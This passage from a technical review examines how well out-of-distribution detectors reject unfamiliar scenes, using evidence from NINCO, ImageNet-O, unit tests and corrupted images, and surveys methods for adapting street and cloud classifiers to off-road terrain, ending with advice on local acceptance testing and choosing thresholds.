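| ConvNeXt-B | Cosine | 13.2% | 19.8% | 15.0% | 44.2% |

With confidence as the score, both networks accepted between 13% and 29% of these scenes, far fewer than the four in five landscapes that a ResNet accepted in the original 2021 tests. Part of the difference comes from newer networks and larger pretraining collections, and part from cleaner images. Most of the scenes were also easier than the average NINCO class. The hardest classes, such as the Galápagos fur seal, closely resemble an ImageNet class. ImageNet models confuse the fur seal with a sea lion, and Mahalanobis distance on the ViT accepted 98% of the fur seal images.

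The samples are small. The sky class has 68 images, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the cosine score's advantage over confidence on the ViT is a difference of only five photographs. But the energy score's failure on the sky with ConvNeXt is too large to be chance. It accepted almost two thirds of the skies on ConvNeXt, compared with a quarter on the other network.

NINCO has no dunes, badlands or snowfields. A fuller set of landscapes would be hard to put together for ImageNet models, because "valley", "seashore" and "lakeshore" are ImageNet classes.

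### Blank frames and simple patterns

Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of 400 synthetic images that should be among the easiest for a detector to reject, including plain black, white and grey frames, stripes, blobs and several kinds of noise. They call these sets unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on software, and count a detector as failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

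Many detectors failed, including some that did well on photographs. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white, grey and single-coloured frame. On the pretrained ViT, ViM rejected every black frame but accepted every white one and 46% of the grey ones. The cosine score failed several tests on only seven networks.

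A camera can produce a black or white frame when it breaks or something covers the lens. Outdoors, wet snow on the lens or very dense fog might look almost plain white or grey, although the unit tests include no real pictures of either. An average over many kinds of photograph would hide a model's failure on such frames, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed unit tests separately.

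### Images chosen to fool a particular network

ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 photographs chosen because a detector failed on them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet, and removed the 1,000 ImageNet classes. From the rest they kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of its known classes with high confidence, then selected the good ones by hand. They wanted to measure worst-case performance on real, unaltered photographs. Other networks made similar mistakes, and DenseNet-121's detection performance was close to chance.

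A test set made only of images that fooled one detector cannot show how often a detector fails in ordinary use, and it can distort comparisons. Suppose two equally good detectors each accept 10% of 10,000 OOD photographs, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the 1,000 photographs that the first detector accepted, its FPR95 would be 100%, while the second detector's would be about 10%. Real detectors make overlapping mistakes, so the distortion is smaller in practice. But ImageNet-O still puts confidence, the score used to select its images, at a disadvantage against scores that work differently.

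Choosing images that a network classifies confidently may also have contaminated ImageNet-O with images of listed objects. A network is often confident because the object really is there, so this method tends to pick such images unless someone removes them. Bitterwolf and colleagues found listed objects in 20.2% of their ImageNet-O sample. Some ImageNet-O categories overlap with ImageNet classes under another name, such as "analytical balance" with "scale".

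ImageNet-O has an advantage over Places because its photographs come from the same kind of source as ImageNet's, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in style. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that in some earlier tests, low-level image statistics alone are enough to identify the OOD images.

### New content without a new style

A detector could do very well on dunes and skies by checking only whether a photograph has a single object in the middle, as a typical ImageNet photograph does. It would use no information about the classes, so it would accept a centered animal that belongs to none of them and reject a dog at the edge of a field, even though "dog" is one of the classes.

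*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) presents a test set designed to expose such detectors. Its creators hand-picked new classes from ImageNet-21K, leaving out those that were ambiguous in meaning or appearance. Because the pictures come from the same larger collection as the familiar ones, the two groups differ mainly in semantics. On this set, many modern detectors lost their advantage over simpler ones, and the creators conclude that many detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. This conclusion is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument that detectors measure the wrong thing.

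A detector that responds to style may be good enough for rejecting dunes, but it becomes a problem when the same system also has to accept a car on a forest track. A low FPR95 on landscapes does not show whether it would accept that car, because the standard tests use familiar images in their usual style.

### Familiar objects in fog or snow

The same detector can look good or bad depending on what the test treats as the right decision in bad weather. Suppose a street camera takes 100 photographs of vehicles in heavy snow. The classifier labels 70 correctly, and the detector accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 mislabeled ones.

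| Rule for the right decision | Detector's mistakes |
|---|---|
| Accept every image that shows a listed class | 30 of 100 |
| Reject every image that looks unlike the training data | 70 of 100 |
| Accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly | 20 of 100 |

The last rule fits most practical uses best, but it means a detector's result can change with the classifier even if the detector stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare OOD images only with familiar images that the classifier labels correctly, and separately test how well a score finds ordinary mistakes.

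Lee and colleagues follow the first rule in their experiments with corrupted images, where a detector must accept every ImageNet photograph, even if the classifier can no longer recognise it. For RegNetY-16GF, the table compares the average AUROC over five OOD sets with and without corruption. ODIN adjusts softmax confidence with a temperature and a small change to the input, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients.

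| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.910 | 0.507 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |
| Confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Energy score | 0.855 | 0.762 |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| GradNorm | 0.573 | 0.774 |

Corrupting the images almost reverses the detectors' ranking. Relative Mahalanobis distance was the best of these on clean images but no better than guessing on corrupted ones, while GradNorm rose from near guessing to second place. The detectors that rely on statistics from clean training images worsened most, probably because noise or blur moves the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images away from those statistics.

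How much a detector's performance drops also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, ViM fell from 0.851 to 0.588, staying slightly ahead of confidence, which fell from 0.798 to 0.570. On ImageNet, maximum concept matching with CLIP fell from 0.964 to 0.814.

These figures are averages over all 15 corruptions, so they don't isolate performance in fog or snow. Lee and colleagues were also comparing these detectors with their own, DART, whose benefit is clearest under severe corruption. Still, a good score in clear conditions seems to be weak evidence of how well a detector works in bad weather.

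### Do the rankings hold for other networks?

NINCO's results cover 26 networks and show that a detector's success can depend on the network. Mahalanobis distance had a lower mean FPR95 than confidence on 15 networks and a higher one on the other 11. It was 24 points better on the best ViT and 24 points worse on an EfficientNet trained with a very large private image collection. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an image's distance to the average of all training images, was more consistent and beat confidence on 22 networks, though it also failed many unit tests.

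Pretraining affects detection even when the architecture stays the same. With relative Mahalanobis distance, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a mean FPR95 of 31.2%. The same architecture had 57.1% with no pretraining, and 50.5% and 53.7% with two versions of CLIP pretraining. The CLIP versions were slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the ImageNet-21k version, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to detection performance. ImageNet-21k includes many of NINCO's classes, which could have given the network pretrained on it an unfair advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the NINCO classes that are in ImageNet-21k with those that are not, and found no substantial difference in the benefit of pretraining.

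The choice of OOD images also changes how the detectors rank. On the older, contaminated sets, ViM was the best detector for the pretrained ViT and relative Mahalanobis distance came sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance was best and relative Mahalanobis distance second.

Krumpl and colleagues, whose study Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise, tested 21 detectors with eight OOD sets on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best for all the recipes. On average, detection improved as accuracy rose to the original recipe's level, then declined slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images.

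Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for patterns in these changes by comparing 22 scores on small-image datasets. They used statistical tests to group the scores tied for first place. On VGG-13, an older convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit did best on near-OOD images. For more distant images, the leading group shifted towards scores that compare features with class averages or with the boundaries between classes. On fine-tuned vision transformers, scores based on the feature residual, or on how well a few main directions reproduce the features, were among the best at every distance.

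They also tried to predict the best detectors for a new network without any OOD images, as anyone adapting these methods to a street model would have to do. Their predictor uses eight measurements of the network's last layer, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster around their average. After training on VGG-13 networks, it produced a shortlist of about eight detectors for each of a group of ResNet-18 networks. The researchers then measured the difference in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22.

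| Choice of detectors | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed detector | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduced the gap by 55% to 80% compared with always using one detector. Much of that reduction comes from shortlisting eight detectors instead of one, as the random shortlists show, and a user would still have to choose among the eight. The method also did not carry over well to 47 ImageNet networks or to fine-tuned vision transformers, where the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

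### Street and factory models

The unstable rankings are another reason not to apply ImageNet results directly to street or factory models. The best detector for one ImageNet network can be among the worst for another, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold when the training images, classes and task all change. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that their results may not extend to segmentation.

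The contamination problem carries over, but its size depends on the model's label list. If 8% of the photographs in a hillside collection show a distant car, a perfect detector for the three-class street classifier would have an FPR95 of about 7.6%. Nearly every hillside photograph contains a class on a Cityscapes model's list, so the collection is useless for whole-image tests of that model. Developers would instead have to mark the individual pixels that have no valid label.

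There are two more reasons to doubt that the results apply to factory models. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that class imbalance, which is typical of factory data, would harm logit-based scores before others, but they have not tested this. They also warn that CLIP, which they use to sort OOD images by distance, may poorly represent defects such as a scratch on a known part. Scratched bottles could then be rated as very close to intact ones, or hardly different at all.

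The unit tests are the easiest part to transfer because black, white and striped frames contain no product or vehicle. A failed lamp above an assembly line would produce an image close to the black frame. Passing these tests would not show that a detector can reject a hillside, but if it accepts a black frame as an intact bottle, testers have found a fault without needing landscape photographs.

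## What makes a model usable in natural scenes it was not trained on?

A detector can stop a street classifier from labelling a dune "car", but developers have to change or replace the classifier to get the dune labelled correctly. Their options depend on whether they have labelled photographs of the new terrain, unlabelled ones or none.

### Labelled photographs of the new terrain

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new labelled images, usually in small steps so that it keeps most of what it has learned. If the new scenes contain things the network has no class for, developers also add classes. Adding the class "cloud" to a street classifier with three classes and 512 features requires 512 new weights and a constant in the last layer, which produce a fourth logit. Training only the last layer takes few images, but it works only if the features already differ between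 clouds and cars. Otherwise developers have to retrain earlier layers too, and should keep street photographs in the training set so that the network doesn't get worse at its old classes.

General-purpose datasets help little with the new labels. *RMAE ProGRess Advancing Semantic Segmentation in Unstructured Environments* (2026) notes that off-road classes are sparse in Cityscapes and in ADE20K, another widely used segmentation dataset.

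Models can score high when they are trained on enough suitable labels. *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Kim, Lee and An, 2025) reports an mIoU of 88.8% on GOOSE validation images for a large network trained only on GOOSE. The challenge used nine broad categories, including vegetation, natural ground and sky, but not water. Leaving out water probably explains part of the gain over DDRNet, which scored 70.23% on a list that included it.

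A shorter class list can also hide where a model fails in a new place. *OFFSEG* merges the off-road classes into sky, traversable ground, non-traversable ground and obstacles. Between RUGD and the unfamiliar campus, its network's mIoU fell only from 80.17% to 74.38%, but the IoU for obstacles fell from 90.20% to 66.58%.

The main drawback of detailed off-road labels is the labour they require. *COARSE* (2025) calls them prohibitively expensive and instead combines roughly drawn labels, DINOv2 features and many unlabelled images. The system predicts labels, known as pseudo-labels, for the unlabelled images and then trains on them.

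### A classifier built for the sky

Developers can also train a new model on photographs of the new domain. Rosenberger, Dorninger and Weissmann (2025), in *Deriving WMO Cloud Classes From Ground-Based RGB Pictures*, trained a cloud classifier on pictures from four cameras in Vienna that together cover almost 97% of the visible sky. The labels came from professional observers at a weather station about 2 km away. The labels follow the World Meteorological Organization's scheme, which has ten classes for each of three height levels, including one for no cloud.

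Several kinds of cloud can appear at once, so the network does not use softmax. Each class has its own sigmoid function,

p_k = 1 / [1 + exp(−z_k)]

and the 30 values need not sum to 1. The system reports every class with a value above 0.5, which can mean several classes or none. It can therefore leave a picture unlabelled, although nothing in its training teaches it to do so for a photograph of a car.

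The researchers trained ten networks of the same design and averaged their outputs. Averaged over all classes, 83% of the system's predictions for a class on the test pictures were correct, and the system found 62% of that class's occurrences. Many errors involved clouds that differ mainly in height. For example, the system confused two classes of stratocumulus, a low layer of rounded masses, 97 times. One of these classes also includes cumulus clouds with bases at a different height, which is hard to judge from a picture. For some classes, in up to about half of the cases, the system missed a label but predicted no wrong one. In one picture with obvious thunderclouds, seven of the ten networks gave the right class a value above 0.5, but the average was about 0.48, so the system did not report that class.

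These scores are too optimistic for rare clouds. One class, a chaotic sky at middle height, occurred only once in more than three years of hourly data. To get more examples, Rosenberger and colleagues added pictures taken up to 15 minutes before or after each observation of a rare class, and then split the collection into training and test sets. Pictures of the same clouds taken a few minutes apart could therefore end up in both sets.

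They also tested the system on 2,280 later observations from the same cameras. For the rarest classes, precision dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the system never predicted almost half of the classes. It did better on common cloud classes but found at most about 40% of the occurrences of each. A model built for the right domain can still fail on new days, even when the camera and landscape stay the same.

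### Unlabelled photographs and CALI

Photographs of new terrain are much cheaper to collect than to label. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled images from a familiar setting, the source, with unlabelled images from the new one, the target. Chen, Pushp and Liu (2022), in *CALI*, use it to predict where a robot can drive. Their method relies on an upper bound from earlier theory:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between source and target + λ

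where λ is a constant that does not depend on the model. Nobody can measure the target error without labels, but training can lower the source error and the distance.

CALI reduces the distance in two ways. For domain alignment, a small network called a discriminator learns to predict from an image's features whether the image came from the source or the target, while the main network learns to produce features that the discriminator cannot tell apart. This aligns the two sets of features overall, but it might match grass in the target with trees in the source.

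Class alignment is more precise. Two classifiers learn from the same source labels, while a penalty keeps their weights different. They tend to agree on target pixels that resemble the source and disagree on the others. For K classes, their disagreement on a pixel is

d = (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_K − q_K|) / K

where p and q are the two classifiers' probabilities. If one classifier gives grass, tree and sky probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, d is 0.27. Training adjusts the classifiers to increase the disagreement on target images and the features to reduce it, which pulls target features towards regions where both classifiers give the same answer.

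Chen and colleagues prove that, if the discriminator is flexible enough, the bound for domain alignment is at least as loose as the bound for class alignment. They therefore use domain alignment as a coarse constraint. CALI starts with it, then switches between the two kinds of alignment at regular intervals, and trains on the labelled source images throughout. Training collapsed when they updated the discriminator before the features, because the discriminator soon separated the datasets so well that the main network got no useful signal.

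The table shows the mIoU on the target images, whose labels the researchers used only for scoring. GTA5 contains street scenes from a video game.

| Source → target | No adaptation | Domain alignment only | Class alignment only | CALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 → Cityscapes | 34.63% | 36.76% | 30.68% | 42.91% |
| RUGD → RELLIS-3D | 32.31% | 37.48% | 24.66% | 41.23% |

Class alignment alone did worse than no adaptation in both tests. On RELLIS-3D it reduced the IoU for sky from 45.07% to 2.31%, whereas CALI raised it to 72.99%. The IoU for dirt stayed at practically zero with CALI. Training on labelled images still seems to help more than adaptation, because HRNet+OCR reached 51.55% after training on labelled RELLIS-3D images, even though it had to distinguish more classes.

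Each test stays within one kind of environment, either streets or off-road terrain, so neither shows whether CALI can adapt a street model to a forest. Adaptation also doesn't add classes to the model. If the target images contain ponds but the source labels have no pond class, alignment may push the features of a pond towards those of a road, which would make the pond harder to detect with a feature-based detector.

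### Training for terrain nobody has photographed

Domain generalisation tries to prepare a model for new places without any images of them. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Relieve Distribution Shifts in Semantic Segmentation for Off-road Environments*, do this by varying the "style" of the training images. They define style as the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel in a layer's output, which reflect the overall appearance of an image. Their method, ST-Seg, replaces these with new values μ′ and σ′:

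new value = σ′ × (old value − μ) / σ + μ′

Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its value at one position is 6. If the mean changes to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5, that value becomes 1.5. It is still one standard deviation above the mean, so the layout of the scene stays the same and the original labels remain valid.

ST-Seg learns from unlabelled ImageNet photographs which styles are realistic, and samples them so that training includes rare styles as well as common ones. Changing the style can also disturb texture, which matters for soil and leaves. To limit this, a penalty keeps the features of natural surfaces close to those from a second network trained to recognise natural materials.

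The researchers trained ST-Seg and six other models on RUGD, RELLIS-3D and GOOSE, using eight terrain classes. They tested the models on three unseen off-road datasets and on artificially corrupted images from the training datasets. SegFormer has the same network design as ST-Seg but was trained in the ordinary way.

| Test images (mIoU) | SegFormer | Best of the other five | ST-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
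| Familiar datasets | 82.68% | 82.17% | 81.55% |
| TAS | 39.99% | 53.59% | 56.22% |
| DeepScene | 40.10% | 54.78% | 59.96% |
| YCOR | 34.39% | 36.99% | 40.13% |
| Corrupted images | 56.32% | 55.64% | 69.60% |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise ST-Seg's gain over SegFormer, which is almost 20 points on DeepScene. Its gain over the best alternative on each unseen dataset is between 2.6 and 5.2 points. SegFormer scored highest of the seven models on familiar images but lowest on TAS, so a developer who chose a model by its validation score would have picked the worst one for that terrain. Even ST-Seg's mIoU on YCOR was only about half its score on familiar images.

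*OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds knowledge from an image-text model. The system estimates probabilities for the weather, time of day and road type in a photograph, then multiplies them to get a probability for each combination. If snow gets 0.8, night 0.9 and a dirt road 0.5, a snowy dirt road at night gets 0.36. The system can represent this combination even if the training images showed snow only by day. Each combination has text vectors for drivable and non-drivable ground, and the system averages these vectors across combinations, weighted by probability, to get the scene's "anchors".

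OT-Drive also uses surface normals, which record the direction each patch of ground faces. It matches the features from the photograph and from the surface normals to the anchors using optimal transport, which chooses the matches so that the paired vectors are as similar as possible overall. It then averages the two results to mark the drivable area.

On two scenes from the ORFD dataset whose combinations were absent from training, OT-Drive had an mIoU of 95.16%, compared with 88.81% for the best earlier method. Without anchors and optimal transport, it scored 73.06%. Adding only the anchors raised this to 94.09%, so they account for nearly all of the improvement from the two components.

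Zhao and colleagues then trained on ORFD and tested on ORAD-3D. On four scenes with new combinations, OT-Drive scored 89.79% and the best alternative 75.80%. Over all 26 scenes, the scores were much closer, at 89.74% and 85.87%. The large gains come from tests on only two and four scenes, and the many frames within each scene are not independent tests. The list of weather conditions, times and road types is also fixed, so the tests do not cover conditions outside it.

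OT-Drive has only two labels, drivable and non-drivable, so one of them is correct for every pixel. A pond and a boulder, for example, are both non-drivable. This removes the problem of missing classes for a robot that only needs to know where to drive, but not for a system that has to recognise water.

### Features from large pretrained models

Developers can often use the features of models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 without changing them. As described earlier, these features brought gains in bad weather. *DINO Soars* (2026) also cites a finding by DINOv3's developers that a version trained on satellite images performed worse on a benchmark of aerial and satellite tasks than the ordinary version, which was trained on natural photographs. This suggests that a broad training collection can be more useful than a specialised one, although results on aerial images are a poor guide to how a model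 will perform on a forest track.

*FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) tested such features on a robot in mixed forest and gravel terrain. It kept a small DINOv3 network fixed and trained only a head, a few extra layers with about 198,000 weights, to predict where the robot can drive. Most versions of the head learned without human labels, from 104,083 frames recorded from an all-terrain vehicle. The simplest labeling method marks as passable the ground that the vehicle's wheels covered in the next two seconds. The other methods extend this label from the wheel tracks to the rest of the same surface, using either groups of similar features or a segmentation model that takes text prompts.

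Four heads were tested on the same route on the same day, over 4.47 km in total. The two trained on extended labels required fewer interventions than the one trained on human labels, and the best drove 99% of the route autonomously. The head trained on wheel tracks alone required frequent interventions. Extending the labels therefore seems to help, although one route on one day is limited evidence.

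The comparison with human labels isn't entirely fair, because that head was trained on only 2,952 images. The automatic labels also depend on the vehicle. Bonilla and colleagues point out that bushes are labeled passable if the vehicle can crush them, so a smaller robot trained on those labels may get stuck.

### Naming things outside the list

An image-text model can label a cloud without further training, but only if "cloud" is one of its prompts. In the earlier example, the model divided probability among only the three street prompts and gave "car" 0.63. Adding the prompt "cloud", with a scaled similarity of 5, gives "cloud" a probability of 0.93 and lowers "car" to 0.05.

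Systems that accept any list of words in this way are called open-vocabulary models. Their answers still depend on the list. If the user adds "smoke" and its value is 4.8, "cloud" drops to 0.53 and "smoke" gets 0.43, although the photograph is the same. The text-prompted labels for the robot came from 11 terms, including "mud", "puddle" and "tall grass". The list has no term for snow or a fallen log, so a system limited to those terms could not label either correctly.

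Models that describe a picture in their own words don't need a fixed list of labels. They can describe a scene as "a low cloud over a hillside", which no street classifier can do. But they can also call the cloud smoke, mention an animal that isn't there, or leave out the only thing that matters, as vision-language models did when they missed smoke in the wildfire test. The system using the model then has to turn the description into a decision, such as whether to stop, and two correct descriptions of the same hillside may lead to different decisions.

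### A local acceptance test

Developers cannot tell from these results whether a particular model will work on a particular hillside. To find out, they need photographs taken there with the camera they plan to use, covering the seasons, weather and terrain the model will encounter. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) presents a test set of this kind, with more than 700 hand-picked and labelled images from three domains, for evaluating both segmentation and uncertainty estimates.

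The test photographs should come from different days and drives than the training photographs. Bonilla and colleagues kept each drive whole when they split their data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and having them in both sets would have inflated the scores. The cloud classifier shows how large this effect can be. Where possible, two people should label each photograph independently, because their disagreements show how much accuracy developers can reasonably expect. They are likely to disagree at the unclear terrain boundaries that Choi and An describe.

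Developers should measure separately how accurately a model identifies things it has labels for and how well it rejects things it doesn't. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds that existing segmentation methods often struggle to tell a changed setting from a new kind of object. A single combined score could hide a failure at either task. For example, a model with a label for cars but not for clouds could reject every cloud by rejecting every photograph, but it would then find no cars.

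The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs. The classifier labels 700 correctly and mislabels 100, and the other 200 show nothing on its list. The table gives invented results for three thresholds, including totals that weight mistakes by how serious they are. A "needless rejection" is a rejected photograph that the classifier had labelled correctly.

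| Threshold | Wrong labels accepted | Needless rejections | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a wrong label is 10 times as bad | Cost if a needless rejection is 5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 10 | 190 | 1,810 | 230 |
| Medium | 90 | 50 | 140 | 950 | 340 |
| High | 30 | 200 | 230 | 500 | 1,030 |

A robot that might drive into a pond should use the high threshold. The low one suits a photo archive where mistakes are harmless and staff must check every rejected picture. Developers should choose the threshold on one part of the test photographs and measure the results on the rest, because the best threshold for one sample partly reflects chance. They should also adjust the counts if the proportion of unfamiliar scenes will differ between the test and actual use.

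Even a perfect result proves little if the test is small. If a model's true error rate is e, its chance of making no mistakes on n independent photographs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Photographs tested without a mistake | Error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
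| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The cloud classifier's test set had seven pictures of a chaotic sky, so even if the classifier got all seven right, its true error rate on such skies could still be about one in three.

Testing a model on each combination of conditions takes many photographs. With four seasons, four kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain, 1,600 photographs leave 20 for each combination. If the model made no mistakes on any of them, its overall error rate would probably be below 0.2%, but its error rate on wet rock in autumn fog could still be almost 14%. Developers who can't collect 300 photographs of every combination should collect the most for those in which a mistake would be most harmful.
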